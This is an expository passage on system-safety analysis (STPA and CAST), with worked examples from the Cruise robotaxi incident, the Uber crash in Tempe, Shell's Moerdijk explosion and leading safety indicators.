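The taxi eventually stopped because the woman's body resisted its movement, which made the wheels turn by different amounts. The software treated this as a mechanical fault and never detected that someone was underneath, so its response limited her injury only by luck. Koopman writes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

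According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". Few analysts would have predicted this sequence of events, but they didn't need to predict it to identify the unsafe command. "The planner pulls over when a person is beneath the taxi" doesn't specify how the person got there, so it also covers a cyclist who fell or a child who crawled under a parked taxi. That sentence is much easier to write after the accident. To write it beforehand, someone had to include the space beneath the taxi in the analysis.

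### Why a controller would give the command

In step four, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how a UCA could occur or how a safe command could fail to take effect. To explain a UCA, they work back from the command. Leveson and Thomas give four general causes: the controller breaks down, it receives an unsafe instruction from another controller, its process model is wrong, or its control algorithm (the rule for choosing commands) is flawed. The Cruise accident involved a wrong process model and, arguably, a flawed algorithm.

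The software recorded a collision on the taxi's side, although the woman was in front. It was designed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to continue a scenario until it explains why the process model was wrong. Here, the software located the impact using its tracking data from just before the collision. The woman was so close to the bumper that the laser sensors could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane.

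The process model contained a second error. The taxi was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, so it didn't need to move. But its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software calculated that the taxi still had some way to go. According to the investigators, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was if the model had represented either the impact or the lane edge correctly. An analyst who considered only the map error might have expected the taxi to park badly and nothing worse. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes one at a time for this reason.

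Missing feedback can also make a process model wrong, but here the taxi had some of the feedback it needed. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the taxi came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. A sensor under the taxi would add missing feedback, and better image processing would use what the taxi already had. The remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.

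Even with correct information about where the woman was, the software might still have pulled over. It treated any struck object other than a vehicle as a person, so mistaking her for debris does not explain why the taxi moved. It placed a possible pedestrian at the taxi's side and pulled over anyway. Under the taxi's hazard H-1, that command would be unsafe even if she had been beside the taxi, which points to a flaw in the algorithm as well as the process model. Koopman thinks a taxi should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, and should not move until it has established where everyone is. He suggests that Cruise may have preferred to clear the road quickly because its stranded taxis had drawn heavy criticism.

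The investigators describe an impact location as front, rear, left or right. Cruise blacked out some of the other variables the software used to choose a response, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them represented a person beneath the taxi.

Thomas's context tables can help designers choose what a controller should assume when it lacks information. If a train-door controller wrongly registers that the train is at a platform, it may open the doors over the track. The opposite error leaves the doors shut, which causes none of his listed hazards unless there is an emergency. He therefore suggests that the controller assume there is no platform when its sensors give no signal. The equivalent for the taxi is to assume after a collision that someone may be underneath until there is evidence otherwise, although a taxi that waits may block the road.

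Some loss scenarios involve no unsafe command. The planner might order the taxi to stop, but the brakes might not respond, or they might respond and the taxi still slides on ice. The remote staff might send "stop" over a mobile network that delivers it several seconds late. In one of Leveson and Thomas's aircraft examples, the brakes do not respond to a controller because an earlier command switched them to a backup mode that bypasses that controller. To include security, analysts ask whether an attacker could block, alter or forge the command or the feedback.

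Step four has no proof like the one for the four types. Leveson and Thomas's lists of causes repeatedly end in "etc.", and a scenario can always go into more detail. Two teams with identical lists of UCAs could therefore end their analyses at different points.

### A more structured search for causes

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, tries to give this step a structure like that of step three. His newer procedure sorts scenarios into four classes, according to where in the control loop things go wrong. For the taxi with a person beneath it, the classes might produce:

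| Where the problem arises | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller receives correct information but gives an unsafe command | The sensors show a person beneath the taxi, but the planner's rules put clearing the lane first |
| The controller receives wrong or incomplete information | No sensor detects the person, and the planner pulls over |
| The command is safe but does not reach the vehicle properly | The planner orders the taxi to stay still, but the order arrives after the taxi has moved off |
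| The command arrives but the vehicle does not respond safely | The taxi applies its brakes but slides down an icy hill |

The analyst starts with these broad scenarios and looks for a design change that would deal with each. The analyst breaks a scenario down into more detailed causes only if there is no such change. This can save work and cover causes that nobody has listed. For example, a taxi could be required to stay still after a collision until someone has checked around and beneath it. This rule would protect a trapped person whether the planner's error came from a hidden body, a bad map or a dirty camera.

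Thomas provides a template for scenarios in which the information was correct. In the template, the controller gives the command in the dangerous context even though a named input correctly indicated that context. The analyst then asks why. Possible answers include the controller's assigned responsibilities, its algorithm, its process model, the way it interprets inputs, its current mode and conflicting information from elsewhere.

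Thomas applies the template to the Mars Polar Lander. When its software cut the engines, the touchdown input correctly showed that the craft was still in the air, and only the stored value was wrong. An analyst who looked only for bad sensor readings at the moment of shutdown would have missed the wrong stored value. Thomas's question leads the analyst to it, because a stored value is one of the few things that could make the software act contrary to its sensor readings.

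His prompts for process models cover this too. The analyst checks whether a value is wrong from the start, is updated incorrectly, changes too late, or stops changing too soon. In the Cruise accident, the software's tracking of the woman became intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her. Koopman likens this to forgetting that a pedestrian was nearby.

Thomas lists trials over eight years in nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, cars and software, and reports that the procedure found overlooked scenarios every time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a second look at a system is likely to find something new whatever the method. He acknowledges that the procedure takes longer to teach and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. He also says its formal structure could allow proofs about how many scenarios an analysis covers. Such a proof would have the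 same limit as the one for the four types, because the scenarios begin with UCAs the team has already written.

### Testing assumptions in simulation

Many loss scenarios depend on assumptions about the surroundings, such as that the sensors will keep track of anyone the taxi hits. Engineers can test these assumptions in simulation by varying the conditions and recording every run in which a hazard occurs. A check for H-1 would flag any run in which the taxi moves while a person is too close, however the person got there. The engineers could then trace the cause of the hazard in that run and find a scenario that nobody had written down.

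A simulation can also show that an assumption is wrong in an unexpected way. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the car slid out of its lane on snow, although it usually had room to stop. An analyst could add this as a loss scenario in which the command to brake is reasonable for a dry road but dangerous on snow.

Simulation is particularly useful for events too rare to appear in road tests. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a month after the accident, estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's vehicles had driven a little over five million miles in total, which at those rates would give only a 5% to 39% chance of even one such collision.

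Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and simulating comparable situations to reach its estimate. It also updated the collision software and said the new version would have kept the taxi still. By then, the engineers knew to simulate a pedestrian lying low in the taxi's path. A simulation before the accident could have revealed the problem only if simulated pedestrians could end up under a vehicle and the simulated laser sensors could stop detecting someone close to the bumper. If the simulator threw every struck pedestrian clear, the software could have passed millions of runs without the situation ever occurring.

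## Working back from an accident with CAST

An accident or near miss gives investigators a scenario that the designers either overlooked or failed to prevent. CAST analysts study it with the same control structures, process models and unsafe control actions (UCAs) as STPA. But they already know the outcome, which narrows the search and makes it easy to blame whoever was closest to the accident.

### The five parts of the method

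The 2019 CAST handbook divides the work into five parts. According to the summary in Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, analysts do the following:

| Part | Question | What analysts record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assemble the facts | What happened, and which hazard and constraint did it involve? | System boundary, loss, hazard, constraint, events, state of the physical equipment |
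| 2. Model the control structure | Who or what was supposed to prevent this hazard? | Controllers, commands, feedback |
| 3. Analyse each controller | What did it contribute, and why did that seem right at the time? | Responsibilities, UCAs, flaws in the process model, context |
| 4. Look across the whole structure | What weakened several controls at once? | Communication, safety records, management, culture, economics, changes over time |
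| 5. Recommend changes | How can the structure prevent similar losses? | Changes, who is responsible for them, how to check that they work |

In part one, analysts describe the events without drawing conclusions. They write "the operator did not brake" rather than "the operator failed to brake", because "failed" is a judgement and the neutral wording leads them to ask why. They record these questions and try to answer them in the later parts. In part three, they start with the controllers closest to the physical process and work upwards, because the reasons for one controller's behaviour often lie with the controller above it.

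Many accident investigations look for a root cause. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* describes how investigators trace the chain of events back until they reach one they are willing to call the root. They often stop at an operator's action, because it is hard to trace the chain back through a person's decision. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns that an organisation that fixes only such causes can have the same accident repeatedly. In STAMP, every accident has the same root cause, an inadequate control structure, so analysts have to describe the particular flaws in that structure to explain an accident.

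### Blame and hindsight

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think that they or others could have predicted it. This is hindsight bias, and the CAST handbook treats "should have", "could have" and "if only" as signs of it. To counter the bias, Leveson assumes that almost nobody does something they expect to cause an accident. Analysts therefore ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. Leveson leaves blame to the courts, partly because people who fear blame hide information that investigators need.

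Her example is an explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, in June 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance. They added heat when it was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. But Leveson points out that they expected alarms during a restart, had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and thought the reactor was warming too slowly. They and the plant's designers also believed that the liquid in the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests, so retraining the operators would not have corrected the belief.

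Leveson worked from the official Dutch report, which did not explain every decision. Where a reason was missing, she wrote down the question investigators could have asked. This is more honest than guessing, but a CAST analysis of someone else's report can therefore leave many "why" questions unanswered.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

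*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), published eight months before the official findings, applied CAST and seven other methods to the crash. Researchers have also used the crash to test how reliably people apply CAST. The analysis below is new and takes its facts from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

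For part one, the loss is Herzberg's death. The hazard is a moving test car too close to a person, and the constraint is that the car must keep a minimum distance from people. The system includes the car, its software, the operator, Uber's managers and the public bodies that could restrict the tests. The car's records give these events:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or action |
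|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar first detects her; the software predicts no conflict |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
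| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when it first detected her and 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Investigators found no mechanical defect, and the software had reported no sensor failure.

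The NTSB found that the street was much easier to see at night than video of the crash suggested. In a test after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. Tempe's police chief had earlier suggested that neither a human nor an automated driver could have avoided Herzberg, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions*. The chief had watched the video, in which she seemed to appear from nowhere.

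### The control structure on the night

Part two produces a structure with these main controllers:

| Controller | What it controlled | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal road safety regulator (NHTSA) | Developers | Vehicle standards, voluntary guidance | Voluntary safety reports |
| State of Arizona | Testing on its roads | Executive orders, suspension of testing | None required for cars with an operator |
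| Uber's managers | Operators, software | Training, staffing, design decisions | Videos of operators, test data, operators' reports |
| Operator | The car | Brake, steer, switch off the software | View of the road, tablet, late alert |
| Driving software | The car | Brake, steer, accelerate | Laser sensors (lidar), radar, cameras |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Brakes | Brake | Switched off during the tests |

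The city of Tempe belongs in the structure too, since it used signs and crossings to influence where people walked. Four signs on the central reservation told pedestrians not to cross, but it also had X-shaped brick paving that looked like a path. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

### Why the software did not brake

The software's first UCA was not braking when a person was walking into the car's path. It had detected her in time, but its process model never contained a correct prediction of where she was going.

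The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its classification. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of continuing along it. The software gave unknown objects no goal and assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past positions. Herzberg's classification changed repeatedly, so the software kept treating her as a new object.

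The NTSB writes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to people outside crosswalks. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The missing goal was therefore dangerous in combination with the rule about discarding positions. A rule to keep clear of every moving object would not have depended on how the software classified her, but it would have needed the record of her movement that the software kept erasing.

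The second UCA was that the software did not brake hard once it recognised the emergency. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² (0.71g) and had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software waited one second while it checked the danger and the operator had a chance to act. If it still could not avoid a crash within the limits, it slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

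Uber added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. Its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not connect these collisions with the delay, but they show that sudden braking had risks of its own.

An analyst who looked only at the much-discussed one-second delay would miss a more important setting, the limit of 5 m/s³ on how fast the deceleration could increase. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. If it had begun braking at once, within that limit, a rough calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes gives an impact at about 35 mph (56 km/h), only 4 mph slower than the real one. Raising the limit to 20 m/s³, as Uber later did,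 brings the impact speed down to about 23 mph (37 km/h).

### Why the operator was looking down

The operator had to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. A camera recorded her looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the journey, although Uber banned phone use at the wheel.

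She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet Uber had installed for reporting events, but its data showed that she had not touched it. Her account therefore does not explain why she thought it was safe to look away, and analysts can only infer her reasons from the context. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds and nothing had happened. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation poorly and are worse at noticing its failures when failures are rare. Her mental model was probably that the car could manage without her for several seconds, and most of her experience supported this.

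She also lacked feedback from the software, which gave no alert when it began its one-second delay. Uber had intended the delay partly as time for her to intervene, but the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help.

Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin reacting and still avoid the crash. This calculation is useful for judging the design because it shows that the operator could have been an effective safeguard if something had kept her attention on the road. By the handbook's standard, the wording "would have had" is a sign of hindsight bias, but the calculation is a hindsight error only if someone uses it to explain why she looked away.

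### Why Uber relied on one operator

Uber's managers were responsible for protecting the public from the limitations of unfinished software. They relied mainly on the operator to do this and had removed two other safeguards.

One was Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system working. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British test centre, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly.

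The other safeguard was a second person in the car. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. The new tablet made recording simple enough for one person to do both jobs, which let Uber run more cars. The second operator's official task was to take notes, but a colleague in the next seat could also have noticed a hazard or seen the first operator using a phone.

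A camera in each car recorded the operator, but managers rarely watched the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. This dealt with the individuals, but the same evidence could have led managers to ask whether anyone could stay attentive alone in a car that drove itself. The NTSB found no sign that managers had reviewed any videos of the operator involved in the crash.

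### Why the regulators did not step in

Arizona had the power to suspend Uber's tests, and used it eight days after the crash. Before then, it had little information to base that decision on. An executive order from 2015 required only that someone be able to direct the car if necessary. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies testing empty cars. Companies with an operator on board only had to follow existing laws and regulations, so Uber did not submit a statement.

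Arizona was also trying to attract the industry. Uber left San Francisco for Arizona in December 2016 after California insisted on permits. According to Planetizen's *Failure of Automated Driving Technology Blamed for First Pedestrian Fatality*, Arizona's governor tweeted "this is what OVER-regulation looks like!" about California's decision and invited Uber to test in his state. In CAST's terms, this is context for Arizona's lack of a permit process, since stricter rules might have driven away the companies it wanted.

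NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. A car whose software drives under an operator's supervision does not fit neatly into either category. NHTSA had no safety standard for automated driving. It published guidance covering 12 areas and invited developers to report how they addressed them, but it neither required nor evaluated the reports. By the time of the NTSB's findings, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. Uber submitted its report in November 2018, after the crash.

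### Flaws across the whole structure

Uber delayed braking to reduce the harm from false alarms, switched off Volvo's system to avoid interference, and dropped the second operator because the tablet seemed to make one unnecessary. But the first two decisions made the car more dependent on an alert operator, and the third made an alert operator less likely. In part four of CAST, analysts look for combined effects like this, which are easy to miss when they examine each controller separately.

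Someone at Uber needed to consider these decisions together. The company had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, held that role as an extra duty and so was responsible for both running the tests and judging their risks.

Information also failed to pass between parts of the company, or people failed to act on it. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators said they met jaywalkers routinely. Yet the software had no goal for someone crossing away from a crosswalk. There was a similar gap between the Mars Polar Lander's testers and its software designers. The NTSB does not say whether Uber's software engineers were unaware of jaywalkers or knew about them and left them to the operator, so a CAST team with access to the engineers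 would need to ask.

Investigators using CAST would also need to ask who decided to discard an object's past positions, who approved the one-second delay, and whether anyone reviewed the delay again when Uber removed the second operator from the car. The answers would affect the recommendations. For example, if nobody reviewed the delay again, Uber needs a rule that removing one safeguard triggers a review of the others. Such a rule would not have helped if someone did review it and accepted the risk.

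### Recommendations and the probable cause

For part five, this analysis supports changes at every level. The software should keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and should alert the operator as soon as it recognises an emergency. Uber should monitor operators' attention during the drive. Arizona should examine a company's safety plans before allowing tests, and NHTSA should evaluate developers' safety reports.

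Uber had made many of these changes, and others, by the time the findings appeared. Its software kept objects' past positions, allowed for jaywalkers and braked in an emergency without waiting. Volvo's system stayed on, each car had two operators again, and a camera system sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph, the top speed before the crash.

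The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor both the driving environment and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and not guarding against their complacency, and it traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. It also named as contributing factors Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

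Most of the same facts appear in both analyses because one relies on the other's evidence. The main difference is that the NTSB ranks the causes and puts the operator first, whereas CAST treats her distraction as something to explain. The official statement of cause omits NHTSA, although two of the six recommendations went to it. The others went to Arizona, Uber and an association of state vehicle administrators. None of the six concerned the conduct of individual operators, so the ranking had little effect on the remedies.

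The wording may matter more outside the investigation. Readers can easily mistake a "probable cause" for legal blame, which the NTSB does not assign. Green notes in *Death By Uber 1* that the operator faced charges while Uber escaped liability, but this does not show that the wording influenced the prosecution.

The two approaches also treat the pedestrian differently. In STAMP, a constraint has to hold in a worst-case environment, and people cross in the wrong place on any city street. A legal expert quoted by Stanford CIS (2018) similarly thought that whether she crossed lawfully was only marginally relevant to how well Uber's car and operator performed.

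### What people could have foreseen

Anyone who judges a system after an accident has information that earlier assessors lacked, as the National Academies point out in a discussion of chemical plants. A fair test of foreseeability is therefore what evidence existed before the crash:

| Factor | Evidence before 18 March 2018 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| People cross away from crosswalks | Operators met them routinely and trained for them | Foreseen, but left largely to the operator |
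| Operators stop paying attention | Decades of research; 18 breaches of the phone policy | Foreseeable, with little examination |
| The software loses an object's past positions | Uber wrote the rule | Foreseeable; whether anyone examined its effect on pedestrians is unknown |
| The software does not brake hard in some emergencies | Uber chose the limits and the delay | Known and accepted |
| Several safeguards depend on one operator | Uber made each decision itself | Foreseeable, but apparently unexamined |
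| This exact sequence of classifications and glances | None | Unforeseeable |

Everything about the accident was predictable except the exact sequence of events, which nobody needed to predict. "The software does not brake when a person is crossing away from a crosswalk" is an ordinary UCA that a team could have written in STPA's third step. Nothing in the record resembles Downer's epistemic accidents, in which a well-supported technical belief turns out to be false.

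The absence of deaths in Uber's earlier driving on the route was little evidence that its cars were safe. They had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Stanford CIS puts the American death rate at about one per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, the expected number of deaths over Uber's distance is about 0.006, so even a car several times as dangerous as the average would almost certainly have had no fatal accidents.

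### What one accident cannot reveal

A CAST team models the control structure for the hazard that caused the loss. In the Tempe crash, that hazard was a collision with a person. The analysis would not lead the team to ask whether the cars blocked fire engines or leaked recordings of passers-by, since neither played any part in Herzberg's death.

A single crash also does not show how common its causes are. Other operators may have looked at their phones for just as long without hitting anyone, and the software may have misclassified many pedestrians who were never in danger. Without data from uneventful trips, analysts cannot tell which factor raised the risk most. Near misses can supply some of this data, and CAST works on them too. The operator's 26.5-second glance on the previous lap would have been a good subject for a CAST analysis, but nobody had watched the video.

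If an STPA analysis exists, a CAST team can compare the accident with it and add whatever was missing to the hazard list. The handbook's summary in Ecosyste.ms gives three explanations for a mismatch: the analysts missed the scenario, they found it but nobody controlled it effectively, or the system changed afterwards. Uber's crash has elements of all three. The software's design did not allow for jaywalkers, the training allowed for them but relied on the operator, and the company then removed the operator's colleague.

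Analysts can record a fact about an accident and still not use it if it doesn't bear on the question they are asking. The NTSB recorded that the impact pushed Herzberg under the car, which carried her along, and that she came to rest 75 feet (23 metres) up the road. Its recommendations were about preventing such a collision, and none dealt with what an automated car should do once a person is underneath it. Four years after the findings were published, Cruise's taxi pulled over with a woman beneath it.

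## Repeating the analysis as the system and its use change

A team that finishes STPA's four steps has analysed one version of a system, used as the team expected. The design and use will change, and the first analysis will have gaps that only later work exposes. Analysts therefore repeat the steps within days while they are still writing the first analysis, over months as engineers add detail to the design, and for years once the system is in use.

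### Mismatches within one analysis

The taxi team found that unlocking the doors beside fast traffic was dangerous but matched none of its six hazards. It can add a seventh, H-7: a taxi lets people out into the path of moving traffic [L-1]. The first control structure contains 15 commands, and each can be unsafe in four ways, so the team has 60 questions to ask again with H-7 in mind. Some answers will change. For example, the remote staff's "stop" command was a problem in a fast lane mainly because the taxi would block the road, but now the team must also consider that a passenger might get out. Preventing H-7 also conflicts with preventing H-4, since people must be able to leave a cabin full of smoke wherever the taxi is.

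A hazard that no command seems to cause can also be a sign that the diagram is incomplete. H-6 is the release of recordings to someone with no right to them, but none of the 15 commands releases a recording. Somebody at the company must answer requests for video from the police, insurers and passengers, and that person is not on the diagram.

Both checks compare one part of the analysis with another, so they cannot find a harm that is missing from every part.

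### Refinement during design

Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA while the system is still a concept and refining the analysis along with the design. Each refinement adds commands and feedback to examine. Suppose the engineers require a taxi to stay still after a collision until someone has checked around and beneath it. They add a camera under the car and give the remote staff a new command, "clear to move". This command can itself be unsafe if the staff give it when a person is beneath the taxi [H-1], or give it too late when an ambulance is waiting behind [H-3]. The team then has to identify possible causes, such as a muddy lens or a worker looking at video from the wrong taxi.

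Doing this early is much cheaper. Leveson argues that changes to a finished design are very likely to introduce other problems, and that late changes to requirements can cause a project to fail. At that stage, people come under pressure not to find anything serious. She cites the inquiry into a Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, which found that safety work on the aircraft had concentrated on showing that it was safe instead of looking for unsafe features.

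### Reopening the analysis in operation

Once the system is in use, both incidents and changes are reasons to repeat the analysis. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) calls for a complete review whenever a listed hazard occurs, even if no loss follows. The engineers thought they had eliminated or prevented the hazard, so either their process was flawed or they were wrong about how people would use the system. Repairing only the immediate fault would leave a flawed process in place. By this standard, a taxi blocking a fire station's entrance for a minute calls for a complete review even if no fire engine is delayed.

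Analyzing accidents with CAST adds new constraints to the list. One from the Cruise accident is that the taxi must not pull over when a person is beneath it. One from the Tempe crash is that managers who remove one safeguard must review the others. Each new constraint needs its own feedback. To follow the second, for example, managers need a record of which safeguards depend on which.

A review that starts only after a hazard occurs may come too late to prevent the loss, so Leveson wants companies to look for earlier signs.

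### Assumptions and leading indicators

Companies have long looked for leading indicators, which are signs that an accident is becoming more likely. Many companies track general measures such as leaks or overdue maintenance. NASA was collecting 600 measures a month on the space shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia in 2003, and according to Leveson none of them helped predict the loss.

Leveson proposes deriving leading indicators from the assumptions that a particular safety analysis depends on. Each indicator is a sign that one of these assumptions has failed or is getting weaker. For each indicator, the team writes down the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. Leveson wants the response planned in advance because people tend to explain away unwelcome news. Someone has to be responsible for making the check and following it up, and she suggests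 that this person may need to be independent of the project's managers.

Her main example is TCAS, the equipment that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. It must work for two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because its designers assumed that airliners fly at no more than 600. It must also handle up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The designers expected traffic to reach that density by 1990 and not to exceed it for the next 20 years. Many of the calculations in TCAS depend on this forecast, so someone needs to monitor traffic density and have the calculations redone if it rises too far.

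Other assumptions are about people. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. Safety depended on the assumptions that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS in a conflict, and that airlines trained them to. The control centre had been breaking the first assumption at night for some time. One airline's training had long failed to meet the third, and apparently nobody was checking. Checking the staff roster and the training syllabus would have revealed both problems before the collision.

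Leveson distinguishes between shaping actions, which keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Suppose the taxi company assumes that remote staff will answer a stuck taxi within 30 seconds. A minimum staffing level is a shaping action, and a plan to withdraw taxis when waiting times rise is a hedging action. The company can also set what Leveson calls a signpost, a change named in advance that will require a new analysis, such as expanding to a second city.

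No company can monitor every assumption, so it needs a way to choose which ones to monitor. Leveson proposes that analysts ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. Such estimates can be badly wrong. The Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries were assumed to malfunction once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned in the first 52,000 hours, when the expected number was about 0.005. Leveson accepts that plausibility is arguably the same thing as likelihood, but thinks that choosing between "possible" and "impossible" leaves less room for error than estimating a number.

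Some evidence suggests that the approach is practical. Leveson reports that Ioannis Dokas and colleagues applied a related method, which adds warning signs to STPA, at a drinking water treatment plant. They identified 43 signs. The staff were already using only six of them, and the plant adopted 14. The staff evidently thought these signs were worth watching, but the trial did not test whether they appear before accidents.

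### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

Shell had shut down its Moerdijk plant on 25 May 2014 to replace the catalyst pellets in two reactors, according to the Dutch Safety Board's report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk*. When the explosion happened on 3 June, operators were circulating warm ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon, over the fresh pellets, but some pellets stayed dry. Leveson explains that in these dry zones the ethylbenzene reacted with barium chromate in the catalyst, and there was too little liquid to carry the heat away. As the temperature rose, a second reaction, with copper oxide, released gas, and the pressure burst the reactor. The blast threw sections of the reactor 250 metres, according to *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, from the Dutch engineering institute KIVI.

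The belief that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst came from a sound experiment, but Shell kept it for 37 years while the catalyst and the plant changed:

| Date | Event | Shell's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Shell heats ethylbenzene with the catalyst then in use to 130°C and finds no reaction | Treats ethylbenzene as safe in this process |
| 1999 | A reaction runs out of control at Moerdijk after hydrogen enters too fast | Adds temperature safety devices but keeps the belief that a runaway is impossible |
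| 1999–2000 | Shell compares catalysts from three manufacturers and picks a new supplier | Tests them mainly for normal production, without ethylbenzene |
| About 2010 | A reactor of the same design at Nanhai, China, overheats by hundreds of degrees while warming up | Blames a hydrogen leak |
| 2011 | The supplier changes its process, which leaves more hexavalent chromium in the catalyst | Does not notice the change, which the supplier's safety sheet only implies |
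| 2014 | Shell assesses the risks of the new catalyst | Assumes that it has the same properties as the old one and does no laboratory tests |

Barium chromate is a hexavalent chromium compound, so the change in 2011 mattered to the first reaction. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, also notes that the new catalyst contained more active metals in oxidised form than the one Shell had tested in 1977.

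Leveson suggests that an indicator checking for changes in the catalyst could have controlled the risk. The assumption to record is that ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst while the reactor warms up. In that form, though, it reads like a fact of chemistry, and nobody would see a reason to check it. To give a warning, the record also needs the evidence behind it and the limits of that evidence:

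| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Ethylbenzene does not react with fresh catalyst while the reactor warms up |
| Evidence | One test in 1977, at up to 130°C, with the catalyst then in use |
| Signs of trouble | A change in the catalyst's supplier or composition; a temperature above the predicted maximum at any plant of this design |
| When to check | Before each purchase of catalyst and after each restart |
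| Action | Do not warm the reactor until a laboratory has repeated the test with the new pellets under restart conditions |
| Person responsible | A named safety engineer who does not answer to the production managers |

The first sign would have appeared when Shell changed suppliers, about 14 years before the explosion. A new test at that time might have found the reaction, and a test in 2014, with the additional chromium, probably would have found it.

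The required action matters more here than the sign, because Shell knew it was buying a new catalyst and checked it both times. But the people doing the checks assumed that ethylbenzene was harmless. In KIVI's *Boom what happened*, Shell engineer Marion den Hollander explains that Shell's programme of runaway tests had not covered this reaction because the liquid was considered inert. The tests could not expose that assumption, because it had determined which tests Shell ran. One lesson Shell drew was to have outsiders help review the programme.

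Leveson's choice between "possible" and "impossible" would not have helped either. By her account, Shell's engineers and managers found such an explosion "literally unimaginable", so they would have classified it as impossible. A rule that tied the belief to one catalyst would have worked even for people who were sure of it.

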